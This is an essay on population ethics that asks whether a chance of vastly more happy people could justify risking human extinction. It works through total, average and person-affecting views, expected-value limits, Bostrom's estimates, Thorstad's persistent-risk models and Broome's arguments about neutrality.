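# Risking Human Extinction to Create Vast Numbers of Happy People: The Population Ethics

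## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. Some of these choices are ordinary. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves mentions whether to have another child, how to divide life-saving resources between the young, who may go on to have children, and the old, who will not, and how much to do to stop climate change from shrinking the population that the Earth can sustain. Human extinction is the extreme case, since it would reduce the number of future people to zero. Some ways of reaching a very large and happy population might risk extinction, and the question is whether the prospect of all those people could justify that risk.

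Suppose that an act carries a 1% chance of ending humanity and a 99% chance of a future with a million times as many happy people as there would otherwise be. If nobody performs the act, humanity carries on at its smaller size, and people in the smaller future are just as happy as people in the larger one. To accept the trade, in what follows, is to accept some probability of human extinction in return for a chance of a far larger happy population. The argument for doing so needs six premises:

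1. Adding happy people makes an outcome better, in proportion to their number.
2. The number of people at stake is enormous.
3. Their happiness outweighs the suffering that comes with it.
4. The attempt will not readily turn into something worse than extinction.
5. Expected value is the right way to weigh the chances.
6. It is permissible to expose people now alive to the risk.

If the first five premises are true, accepting the trade is better in expectation than refusing it. The argument includes the sixth premise because an act can be best in expectation and still be wrong.

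The premises also need different kinds of support. How many people could live is partly a question of astronomy and engineering, and *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reproduces scenarios that range from a hundred trillion future lives to 10^45. The chance of the attempt going badly wrong depends on what people attempt and how. But no measurement will show whether an extra happy life makes the world better, or how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

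### Welfare and the ranking of outcomes

A person's welfare, or well-being, is how good or bad their life is for them. Philosophers usually represent it by a number for the whole life, and they assume that the sizes of differences between these numbers are meaningful, so that one person's gain can be twice another's. Zero normally marks the threshold at which a life becomes worth living. A life with some illness and grief but much more enjoyment is above zero, while a life of unrelieved pain is below it.

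An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which. Outcomes here are entire histories of the world, past and future, so they can differ in who ever exists. For example, it is an axiological claim that a history with twenty billion fairly happy lives is better than one with ten billion very happy lives. Someone might use this claim to argue that governments should pay people to have children, but that conclusion is about what governments should do and is not itself axiological.

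A small example shows how the main axiologies differ. Ten people exist, each with welfare of 8. Ten more people then come into existence, each with welfare of 4, and the original ten notice no difference.

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it. The sum rises from 80 to 120, so the addition is an improvement. Derek Parfit, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern debate, formulated a principle of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, his principle is that the best outcome, other things being equal, has the "greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living". A large enough gain in the number of lives can therefore compensate for any loss in their quality.

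The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person, so the number of people matters only through its effect on the average. Here the addition lowers the average from 8 to 6, which makes the outcome worse on this view, even though the newcomers have lives worth living and have taken nothing from anyone.

According to a person-affecting view, outcomes matter because of how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. The original ten are neither better nor worse off, and not creating the other ten would have harmed nobody, so on this view the addition is no improvement. Jan Narveson gave the idea its best-known wording in 1973, which Greaves quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Many people who find this view attractive make an exception for miserable lives. They think there is a reason not to create someone who would suffer terribly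 but no comparable reason to create someone who would be happy, a claim known as the procreation asymmetry.

The online survey *Population Ethics* adds two further families of theories to these three, and both bear on the words "in proportion to their number" in the first premise. Variable value theories behave like the total view when the population is small and approach the average view as it grows. In the version that Greaves sets out, the value of an outcome is average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that levels off towards a ceiling. A happy population a million times larger could then be only modestly better than the smaller one. Critical level theories sum everyone's welfare but subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, for each person, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds that level. If the critical level is 5, the ten newcomers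 at 4 lower the value of the outcome by 10. Someone can therefore agree that extra happy people usually make the world better and still reject the first premise as it stands.

Not every decision about extinction depends on these disagreements. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) describes a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria, with virtual certainty, and averting a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. The total, average and person-affecting views need not differ here in practice. With about seven billion people alive at the time, averting the war would save about 700 million existing people in expectation, even without counting future lives. The trade is different because it sets the deaths of existing people against the creation of additional people, and the axiologies disagree about the value of creating people.

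### Extinction and outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction means that humanity ends and leaves no successors, as it would if a pandemic killed everyone. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, so they would not count the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by such descendants as extinction.

Existential risk covers extinction and also any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent collapse of civilisation would qualify, even if millions of people survived it. So would what Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call value extinction, in which some form of humanity survives but an artificial intelligence controls the future according to values that everybody alive today would consider worthless.

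A future can also be worse than one with no people in it. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor start from the idea that some fates are worse than death for an individual. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, or dependence on a feeding tube, as worse than dying. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, however, and people sometimes change their minds once they live with them. The equivalent for a civilisation would be to survive with most people suffering enormously for most of their lives.

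Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately crude count. A predominantly happy life scores +1, a predominantly unhappy life −1, and a life that never begins 0. A population of 1,000 happy and 400 unhappy people then scores +600. If the numbers are reversed, the score is −600, which is worse than if nobody had existed. They use the count to distinguish a population in which the unhappy outnumber the happy at some point in time from one in which the unhappy are the majority of all the people who will ever live. In the first case, things might still improve enough to make the total positive. They also describe futures in which only a small fraction of people suffer terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Such a future could still have an enormous positive score.

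Two of the six premises depend on this. One, that happiness outweighs the accompanying suffering, applies if the attempt succeeds, since even a very good future of great size would probably contain a great many miserable lives. Classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering and weighs equal amounts of each equally, simply subtracts the suffering from the happiness. Negative utilitarianism, a family of views that give suffering priority over happiness, rejects this simple subtraction. The other premise, that the attempt will not readily produce something worse than extinction, applies if the attempt fails. In the opening case the only bad result is an empty world, but a real attempt might turn out worse.

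### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Someone who chooses by expected value is neutral about risk. In an example from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, such a person considers saving one life for certain exactly as good as a 1% chance of saving 100. A risk-averse person gives bad possibilities more weight than their probability alone would, and might prefer to save the one life for certain.

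In the opening case, let the smaller future have a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. On the total view, the larger future is worth a million. The expected value of accepting is then

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000,

and the expected value of refusing is 1. The zero already registers the years of life that people now alive would lose, because those years are part of the smaller future. It registers nothing about whether anyone had the right to put those people in danger. If the 1% branch led instead to a million times as many people with miserable lives, each as bad as the happy lives are good, it would enter the sum at minus one million.

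The result of the calculation depends on the values put into it. On a person-affecting view, the larger future is worth more than the smaller one only if it is better for people who will exist anyway, so the figure of a million does not enter the calculation. Someone who accepts the figure may still doubt that multiplying and adding is the right way to choose when one outcome is irreversible. The standard illustration of that doubt is the double-or-nothing bet that the economist Tyler Cowen put to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

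### What happens if humanity refuses

People who would risk extinction for the sake of a large future may want to reach that future sooner, to make the future larger than it would otherwise be, or to have a large future at all. These aims differ in what future humanity would have if it didn't take the risk, and so in what it would lose if the gamble ended in extinction.

In the case of haste, humanity will reach the large future anyway, and the gamble only brings it forward. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord provides a way to calculate what that is worth. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve is the happiness minus the suffering at that moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and it equals the average height multiplied by the duration.

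Now move the curve slightly to the left, so that humanity reaches every stage one year earlier. If something external fixes the date of the end, such as the death of the sun, the shift removes a year at today's level and adds a year at the level humanity has reached by the end. The gain is roughly

(final value per year − present value per year) × number of years gained.

The formula does not include the duration of the future, so an extra year at the final level is worth the same whether it follows a million years of history or a billion. If faster progress also brings the end forward by a year, as it might if a dangerous technology causes the end, humanity loses a year at today's level and gains nothing in return. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that the case for general haste depends on how progress is connected to extinction, and very little is known about that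 connection. Whatever the gain from haste, it risks the entire large future that humanity would have had by waiting.

In the opening case, humanity can refuse the gamble and go on living happily as a smaller population, or risk that future for the chance of a larger one. Another version of the gamble aims at a better future instead of a more populous one. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century but, if it survives, can expect a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is therefore 8% of the best. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Forethought is comparing where effort does more good, so its example applies to the gamble only if we also suppose that pursuing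 the better future increases the risk of extinction. Gains of this sort grow with duration because, on Ord's curve, a permanent rise in the level of value is worth the size of the rise multiplied by all the time that remains.

Humanity may also have no large future unless it gambles. It might otherwise remain on Earth, in modest numbers, until a natural disaster wiped it out. Refusing the gamble would then protect comparatively little. By the definition above, permanently refusing the only route to a vast future could even count as an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become.

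Which of these descriptions fits can depend on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting stance on when to develop machines far more capable than people. He compares developing them to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A century's delay may only postpone the benefits for humanity as a whole, but people who die in the meantime never receive them.

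### From what is better to what one may do

If the first five premises are true, accepting the trade is the better option in expectation, but this leaves open whether anyone may accept it. Only consequentialism settles that question immediately, since it makes the rightness of an act depend entirely on the value of its consequences. Other moral theories also have an axiology, as Greaves points out, but they limit how far it governs action through side-constraints and prerogatives. Side-constraints forbid certain acts even when these would produce the better outcome. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with the organs. Prerogatives permit people to do less than the best, such as spending money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere. Ord says his own framework shows how much value is at stake but does not address personal freedoms or unbreakable rules.

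Greaves and MacAskill argue from what is better to what one ought to do without assuming consequentialism. They are defending strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best whenever a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and the prerogatives involved are comparatively minor. They think the most important decisions of the present meet these conditions, and their clearest examples are how to spend money already set aside for charity and which career to pursue. Nobody breaks a serious constraint by donating to one organisation rather than another. It is much harder to show that an act with a 1% chance of killing everyone alive meets the conditions, so the sixth premise of the argument for the trade needs a separate defence.

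Even for charitable spending, critics dispute the step from what would be best to what one ought to do. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism conflicts with a range of views on which small benefits to a great many people do not simply add up until they outweigh a large claim. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, challenges the same step with the non-identity problem: acts that shape the far future also change who will be born, so the people living then could not have been better off under a different policy. Greaves and MacAskill reply that both objections would excuse people from duties they plausibly have. They argue that governments ought to act on climate change, although doing so alters who will exist, and that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could have a duty to do so, although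 the expected benefit to any one other person was tiny. They acknowledge that examples like the soldier's are weak in one respect, because none requires the agent to give up a chance of saving many identified people, whereas the people put at risk by the trade include everyone now living.

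## How much risk a larger population could justify if every happy life counts

Suppose that the total view is correct, that people should choose by expected value, and that humanity would build a good future if it survived the gamble. Philosophers dispute all three assumptions, but together they let us calculate how much extinction risk a larger population could justify. The answer ranges from near-certain extinction to less than one chance in a billion, depending mostly on what would happen if humanity refused the gamble.

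### How many people could live

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives go unlived because humanity has not yet settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He puts the number of stars there at 10^13. If about 10^10 biological people, slightly more than now live on Earth, could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. With lives of about a century, that makes 10^23 lives per century. A century has about three billion seconds, so more than ten trillion (10^13) potential lives go unlived for each second of delay.

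Bostrom's higher estimate is for minds simulated on computers instead of biological people. He assumes that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that a human brain performs at most 10^17. One star could then run 10^25 minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. On this estimate, each second of delay means about 10^29 fewer lives.

Nobody has built such computers, and the higher estimate matters only if a simulated brain has experiences as a biological one does. The lower estimate doesn't need that assumption. Even if only one star in a million could support people, the supercluster would still hold ten million times as many as the Earth does today. Both estimates assume that these people would have lives worth living. Bostrom considers this a weak assumption, since people commonly think that most present lives are worth living, and a civilisation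 able to settle other stars could probably do at least as well.

With numbers this large, even a very small chance of success can dominate a calculation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans eventually colonise the galaxy, with a population a billion times larger that lasts for billions of years. That chance is worth at least a million years of the present population's welfare if welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. If welfare counts for 1.4% less each year, the paper values a future of people living as we do at only 95 years of the present population's welfare.

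### The largest acceptable risk if refusal means staying small

Let the future have a value of 1 if humanity refuses the gamble and remains at its present scale, k if the gamble succeeds, and 0 if humanity dies out. If p is the probability of extinction, accepting is better in expectation when

(1 − p) × k > 1, or equivalently p < 1 − 1/k.

If success would make the future 1% more valuable, so that k is about 1.01, the gamble is worth taking at any risk below about 1%. If success would double the value of the future, the limit is 50%, and if it would multiply the value by 1,000, the limit is 99.9%. In the opening case, where the larger population is a million times the smaller one, the limit is 99.9999%, far above the 1% risk in that case.

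The multiplier k compares the total welfare in two entire futures. It can be large because more people live at once, because humanity lasts longer, or because lives are better. A future with ten times as many people whose lives are each half as good has a k of 5, which gives a limit of 80%. People who have already lived don't affect the limit, because their welfare adds the same amount to every outcome, including extinction.

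Bostrom's lower estimate gives a much larger multiplier. The supercluster could hold 10^23 people and the Earth now holds about 10^10, so if both populations lasted equally long, k would be about 10^13. On the total view, accepting the gamble would be better even if the chance of survival were only slightly more than one in ten trillion. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the total view or expected value. But the result also assumes that humanity would stay small forever if it refused the gamble.

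### Why a large future is usually a reason for caution

Humanity might reach the large future without the gamble, by a slower or safer route. Let q be the probability that it does so after refusing, and suppose that it otherwise stays at its present scale. The value of refusing is then

q × k + (1 − q) × 1,

and accepting is better only if

p < (1 − q) × (1 − 1/k).

When q is zero, this is the same rule as before. When k is very large, 1 − 1/k is almost exactly 1, so the condition is approximately p < 1 − q. The size of the large future cancels out because it affects the value of refusing as well as the value of accepting. Humanity might have reached that future anyway, and extinction would remove that chance.

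Suppose that q is 0.95 and k is a million. Refusing has an expected value of about 950,000. Accepting a 4% risk of extinction is better, with an expected value of 960,000, but accepting a 6% risk is worse, at 940,000. The limit is 5%. Making the large future a billion times larger would multiply all three values by a billion and leave the limit at 5%. Someone who defends a dangerous project by pointing to the number of future people therefore also needs to show that the project makes those people more likely to exist than a safer one would.

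Estimating q means considering everything that could go wrong after a refusal, including wars, stagnation, or another group taking the same gamble later. The rule holds only if surviving the gamble secures the large future, which it might not. If the probability of reaching the large future after surviving is s, the limit becomes 1 − q/s. With q at 0.95 and s at 0.97, the limit falls from 5% to about 2%. If the gamble leaves all the later dangers unchanged, s equals q, the limit is zero, and the only possible gain is an earlier start.

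### What an earlier start is worth

Bostrom argues that losing ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay is a reason to put safety before speed, because anything that destroys humanity would prevent all future lives. He claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

It is easy to reconstruct this claim by assuming that the large civilisation could last for about a billion years. Bostrom measures the lifespan of galaxies in billions of years, and a billion is also how long *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives life on Earth. If the civilisation starts a year late, it loses one year in a billion. If humanity adds one percentage point to its risk of extinction, it loses a hundredth of the whole in expectation. The two losses are equal when the delay is

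0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

On the lower population estimate, 10^23 people at a time for a billion years comes to 10^30 lives. A year's delay loses 10^21 of them, while a percentage point of extinction risk loses 10^28 on average, as many as ten million years of delay. If anything, ten million is too low, since a longer usable span would raise it in proportion. Delay also loses lives only if humanity would have reached the large future. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected loss from each year's delay halves, and the percentage point is equivalent to 20 million years of delay.

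By the same reasoning, bringing the large future forward by a decade justifies an added extinction risk of at most one in 100 million, and bringing it forward by a century justifies at most one in ten million. Toby Ord gets a similar result from the expansion of the universe, which carries entire galaxies out of reach every year. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates that this shrinks humanity's potential by only about one part in five billion a year, and he argues that this proportion is what matters. At that rate, a project that saved a decade but carried a 0.1% risk of extinction would lose 500,000 times as much as it gained.

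So on the total view, haste is almost never worth a noticeable risk, even though delay loses an enormous amount of value in absolute terms. Bostrom notes that speed may matter more on a person-affecting view.

### When waiting is dangerous too

Someone who holds the total view would still gamble if refusing would permanently close off the large future, so that q is close to zero. They would also gamble if humanity were already in serious danger and the gamble offered a way out. If the chance of reaching the large future after refusing is only 60%, then a gamble that would secure it is worth taking at any risk below 40%, because the gamble reduces the total risk even though it creates a new one.

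People can often postpone a gamble instead of refusing it for good, and waiting is better if it lowers the gamble's risk by more than the risk humanity faces from other causes in the meantime. Suppose that a technology would secure the large future but has a 5% chance of causing extinction if people use it today, and that a century of research would lower this to 2%. If humanity also faces a 1% risk from other causes during that century, its chance of success after waiting is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, so waiting is better than going ahead at once, which has a 95% chance. If the risk from other causes is 5%, the chance of success after waiting is only 93%, so going ahead is better. The century itself, worth one part in ten million, hardly affects either calculation.

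This comparison assumes that the other dangers end when the gamble succeeds. If they continue forever, the large future may be worth much less than its potential size suggests.

### Thorstad's challenge to the size of the prize

Some of the people most concerned about extinction think the risk is already high. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) asks what follows if risks of this size persist from one century to the next, without challenging the total view or the use of expected value.

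His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, has two quantities. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries, each multiplied by the chance of getting through it, gives

v × (1 − r)/r.

If r is 10%, the sum is 0.9v + 0.81v + 0.729v and so on, or 9v. If humanity has already survived the present century, that century counts in full and the total is v/r, or 10v. A billion years is ten million centuries, so a constant 10% risk reduces the value of survival to about a millionth of what it would be if humanity were sure to last that long at its present size.

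Extinction is a smaller loss when humanity's expected future is less valuable. Adding one percentage point to this century's extinction risk reduces expected value by a hundredth of 10v, which is a tenth of a century of human life. If humanity were otherwise certain to survive for a billion years, the same increase would reduce it by 100,000 centuries of human life.

Thorstad finds that, in the model, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the initial risk. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, but each point protects a future worth only 5v. Halving a 2% risk removes one percentage point, which protects a future worth 50v. Both reductions are worth 0.5v, or half the value of one century. This may surprise people who believe that the risk is very high and expect that to make reducing it more important.

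His argument affects the trade differently, because a permanent risk lowers the value of both accepting and refusing the gamble. Suppose the larger future has 1,000 times as many people in each century. At a 10% risk per century, it is worth 10,000v if humanity survives the gamble, while the smaller future is worth 10v. The multiplier is still 1,000, so the limit is still 99.9%. The limit falls if the extra people were supposed to come from humanity lasting longer. A gamble that promises a million times as many people by keeping the present population going for a million times as long is worth little if the 10% risk continues, because humanity will almost certainly die out long before then.

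A permanent risk of extinction also makes it much easier to justify hurrying. Delaying the large future by ten years means surviving ten more years of danger first, which at 10% per century adds about a 1% risk of extinction. Avoiding a delay of about ten years would then justify one percentage point of extinction risk, whereas in Bostrom's calculation the delay had to be ten million years. His case for patience depends on expecting a civilisation that survives the near future to last for an extremely long time.

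### If the population keeps growing

It is unrealistic to assume that every century has the same value, especially when the purpose of the gamble is to create a larger population. Thorstad considers futures in which value grows with time, with the square of time, or with its cube. Cubic growth might occur if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed, since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. His formulas give these values for the future as a whole, in multiples of the value of the present century:

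| Risk per century | No growth | Growth with time | Growth with its square | Growth with its cube |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 1,710 | 48,690 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 | about 2 million | about 590 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 1 million | about 2 billion | about 6 trillion |

Faster growth makes the future more valuable at every level of risk, but it also makes the level of risk matter more. Lowering the risk from 10% to 0.1% makes the future about 100 times as valuable with no growth, and about 100 million times as valuable with cubic growth. *High risk, low reward* urges caution about assuming cubic growth forever, partly because demographers expect the human population to shrink and because people would have to keep expanding aggressively for many centuries.

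Growth could also be very rapid and then level off. One participant in an online discussion of Thorstad's *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* expected this pattern. The participant suggested that humanity could eventually create more than a billion times as much value per century as it does now, because it uses so little of the sun's energy. Thorstad replied that he too thought it "bonkers" to assume constant value, and that his conclusions held under several kinds of growth, although he had not modelled this one.

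A rough calculation suggests that the objection is serious. If the risk stays at 10% per century and value jumps to a billion times its present level after ten centuries, humanity has a 35% chance of lasting until the jump, and the future is worth about 3 billion v. If the jump comes after 100 centuries, the future is worth about 240,000v. If it comes after 300, the jump adds less than a thousandth of v to the 9v that the future would be worth without it. Although a constant risk limits how long humanity can expect to last, it doesn't limit how many people live at once, so Thorstad's challenge is much weaker if large-scale settlement could begin soon.

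### Whether the danger will pass

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils" between acquiring the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. Thorstad models this as dangerous centuries followed by a permanently lower risk. With a 20% risk in each dangerous century and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16v if the danger lasts for two centuries. If it lasts for 20, the same cut is worth only 0.4v, because humanity probably won't survive the remaining dangerous centuries anyway. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but more sense to enjoy the time that is left if it lasts for a year.

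For the trade, the length of the dangerous period determines q. Suppose the risk is 10% per century until the danger passes and negligible afterwards, and a very large future follows. If the danger would pass by itself after two centuries, humanity has an 81% chance of reaching safety by waiting, so a gamble that ended the danger immediately would be worth taking at any risk below 19%. That limit rises to 41% if the danger would last five centuries and 88% if it would last 20. A longer dangerous period therefore makes a gamble that permanently ends the danger more attractive, although it makes reducing risk one century at a time less valuable.

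Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts lack detail. He considers greater unity between nations as an example. A country with 5% of the world's population has reason to protect its own people, and merging it into a world government would multiply the number of people it protects by at most twenty. He thinks this would not reduce risk nearly enough to bring lasting safety.

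Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more developed argument. In his economic model, people care less about extra consumption as they grow richer, so they spend more on safety. Under some conditions this spending drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objects that consumption causes the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas the people who think extinction likely mostly blame new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Each country would also prefer to let the others pay for protecting everyone.

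Space settlement would protect humanity against a disaster confined to one planet, such as an asteroid impact. But Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at only one in 10,000, a small part of his one-in-six estimate of the total risk. Thorstad sees little reason to think that a few colonies within the solar system would stop an engineered pandemic. Settlements around distant stars might be safer but would take many millennia to establish. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

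Participants in the online discussion disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. One asked readers to imagine waking from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century, and doubted they would expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st. Another pointed out that the sleeper wakes only if humanity has survived, which is evidence that the risk was lower than people feared. Risk could also rise and fall repeatedly, in which case one safe period would not guarantee the next.

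Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that the time of perils doesn't need to be probable to matter. Suppose someone is 99% confident that extinction risk will stay at 10% per century forever, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will disappear after two centuries and humanity will then survive at its present size for a billion years. If v is the value of one century of human life at that size, the constant-risk scenario adds about 9v to the expected value of the future. The other scenario adds 0.01 × 0.81 × 10,000,000v, or 81,000v. An extra percentage point of extinction risk now therefore reduces the expected value of the future by about 810 centuries of human life, compared with about a tenth of a century if the risk were certain to be permanent.

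Chappell's point about expected value is correct, and it shows that a vast future can't be dismissed merely because it is unlikely. But it doesn't establish the 1%. Chappell accepts that a person may sincerely give that future a vanishingly small probability, and adds that an equally large possibility of harm could cancel it out. His argument also doesn't support the trade in general, because if humanity might reach the vast future by waiting, even a small probability of that future makes extinction much worse.

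Toby Crisford, a reader of the essay, worried that believing in the time of perils requires implausible confidence about later centuries, because humanity can last for millions of centuries only if the risk is tiny in almost all of them. He withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk could fall gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. The expected length of the future would then still have no upper limit, and nobody would have to name a date at which humanity becomes safe.

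But a gradual fall of this kind adds value slowly. If the risk starts at 10% and is 1 in 11 in the next century, 1 in 12 in the one after that, and so on for a billion years, the future is worth about 125v with a constant population. That is more than 9v but far less than ten million v. If each century's value also grows in proportion to time, the total rises to about 90 million v. With a gradual fall in risk, the future becomes enormously valuable only if the population grows as well.

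## Whether creating happy people makes the world better

A future with a million times as many happy people is worth a million times as much only if each additional happy life makes the world better. Many people doubt that it does. They would do a great deal to save a child's life, but they see nothing to regret when a couple decides not to have another child, however happy that child would have been.

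### Why adding people seems neutral

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shows how much everyday policy depends on this attitude. Safer roads save people who go on to have children, who then have children of their own. The total welfare of these descendants eventually far exceeds that of the people saved, yet Broome knew of no economist who had counted the descendants when valuing road safety.

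Broome doesn't think a shortage of resources explains the omission. People already alive use resources too, and nobody wants to be rid of them for that reason. He thinks we regard an added person's welfare as neutral in itself, even though her existence may help or harm others, and that this explains the omission. He calls this the intuition of neutrality. It corresponds to the second half of Jan Narveson's slogan, the part about making happy people.

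Few people are neutral about creating misery, which is why many accept the procreation asymmetry instead of complete neutrality. According to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Narveson was the first to formulate it, in 1967.

As a claim about what is better, neutrality means that a world with an extra happy person is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without her. It can also be a claim about what people ought to do, meaning that her happiness gives nobody a reason to create her. In an earlier paper, Broome illustrates this second claim with a couple deciding whether to have a child. We usually think the child's future happiness gives them no reason to have the child, rather than a reason that their own interests outweigh, so even a small disadvantage to themselves is enough to justify not having the child.

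If happy lives are neutral in both senses, the gamble could be worthwhile only because of what it offered people who will exist anyway.

### Broome's argument against neutrality

Consider three possible worlds. In Absent, a certain woman never exists. In Five she exists with a welfare of 5, and in Nine she exists with a welfare of 9. Everyone else has the same welfare in all three worlds.

Suppose adding her is neutral in the sense that the world with her is exactly as good as the world without her. Then Five and Nine are each exactly as good as Absent, so they are exactly as good as each other. But Nine is plainly better than Five, because it is better for the woman and no worse for anyone else.

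Broome's argument shows that happy lives can't all be neutral if "neutral" means "equally good", but it is compatible with there being one neutral level of welfare. If that level is 5, then Five is as good as Absent, and Nine is better than both. Anyone whose welfare is above 5 then makes the world better by existing, and a vast number of such people could make it much better. Broome allows that the neutral level may depend on how many other people there are and how well off they are, so his argument doesn't establish that value rises in proportion to numbers.

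### Incomparable outcomes

The usual reply is that two outcomes can be incomparable, or incommensurate, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Broome uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces. Perhaps neither option was better. But if they had been exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly safer journey to Britain, would have made that option better, and it seems that such an improvement wouldn't have.

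On this account, Five and Nine are both incomparable with Absent, but Nine can still be better than Five. There is then a neutral range of welfare levels at which adding someone makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding someone whose welfare is below this range makes the world worse. The range may have a top, above which adding someone makes the world better, or it may have no upper limit.

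Broome finds a further problem. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 10. In one world, Alone, a man lives by himself with a welfare of 8. In a second world, Added, the man still has a welfare of 8, and a woman exists with a welfare of 2. In a third, Shared, the man's welfare is 6 and the woman's is 7. Shared is better than Added because total welfare is higher, the distribution is more equal, and the woman, who is worse off in Added, gains a great deal. Added is not worse than Alone, because adding the woman was neutral. So Shared can't be worse than Alone. If it were, Alone would be better than Shared, and therefore better than Added.

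Yet Shared differs from the man living alone in only two ways. The man is worse off, perhaps because he dies at 60 instead of 80, and there is an extra person whose existence is supposed to be neutral. A harm combined with something neutral should make things worse overall, but here it doesn't. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it cancels out harms and benefits to other people.

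Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to change the size of every later generation. If these population changes are neutral in this greedy way, they probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, so global warming is not bad overall. He considers this absurd and concludes that we have to give up neutrality as a claim about goodness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends the neutral range and argues that greediness is acceptable. On his account, outcomes are incomparable because it is permissible for people to rank them differently. If it is reasonable to prefer either of two worlds, it is less surprising that a moderate harm to one person doesn't settle which is better.

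Greediness also makes neutrality much less useful to opponents of the trade. One way to make the neutral range precise is to treat each level in it as a possible neutral level, and to call one outcome better than another only if it is better at all of them. If the range runs from 0 to 10 and future people are at 8, each extra person adds 8 to an outcome's value when the neutral level is 0 but subtracts 2 when it is 10. Accepting a 1% risk of extinction for a population a million times larger is then neither better nor worse than refusing.

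Even certain extinction might be no worse than survival. If eight billion people each lost 4 units of welfare by dying early, the loss would be 32 billion units. If the neutral level is 10, each future life at 8 counts as a loss of 2 units, so preventing 16 billion such births would make up for the early deaths. People who believe in a neutral range therefore need some other reason to condemn the trade, such as a duty not to kill.

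The upper limit of the range also matters. If the range ended at 6, each future person at 8 would add at least 2 measured against any level within it, and a vast population would be better. The lives a utopia promises are the most likely to exceed any upper limit. Neutrality rules out the large prize for certain only if the range has no upper limit, so that adding a life, however wonderful, never makes the world better.

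### Reasons that depend on someone's existence

Broome suggests that neutrality may survive as a claim about responsibility. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. Frick (2020) develops a theory of this sort in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. He thinks other philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something to promote, so that there is always a reason to bring about more of it. On his view, our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on those people existing.

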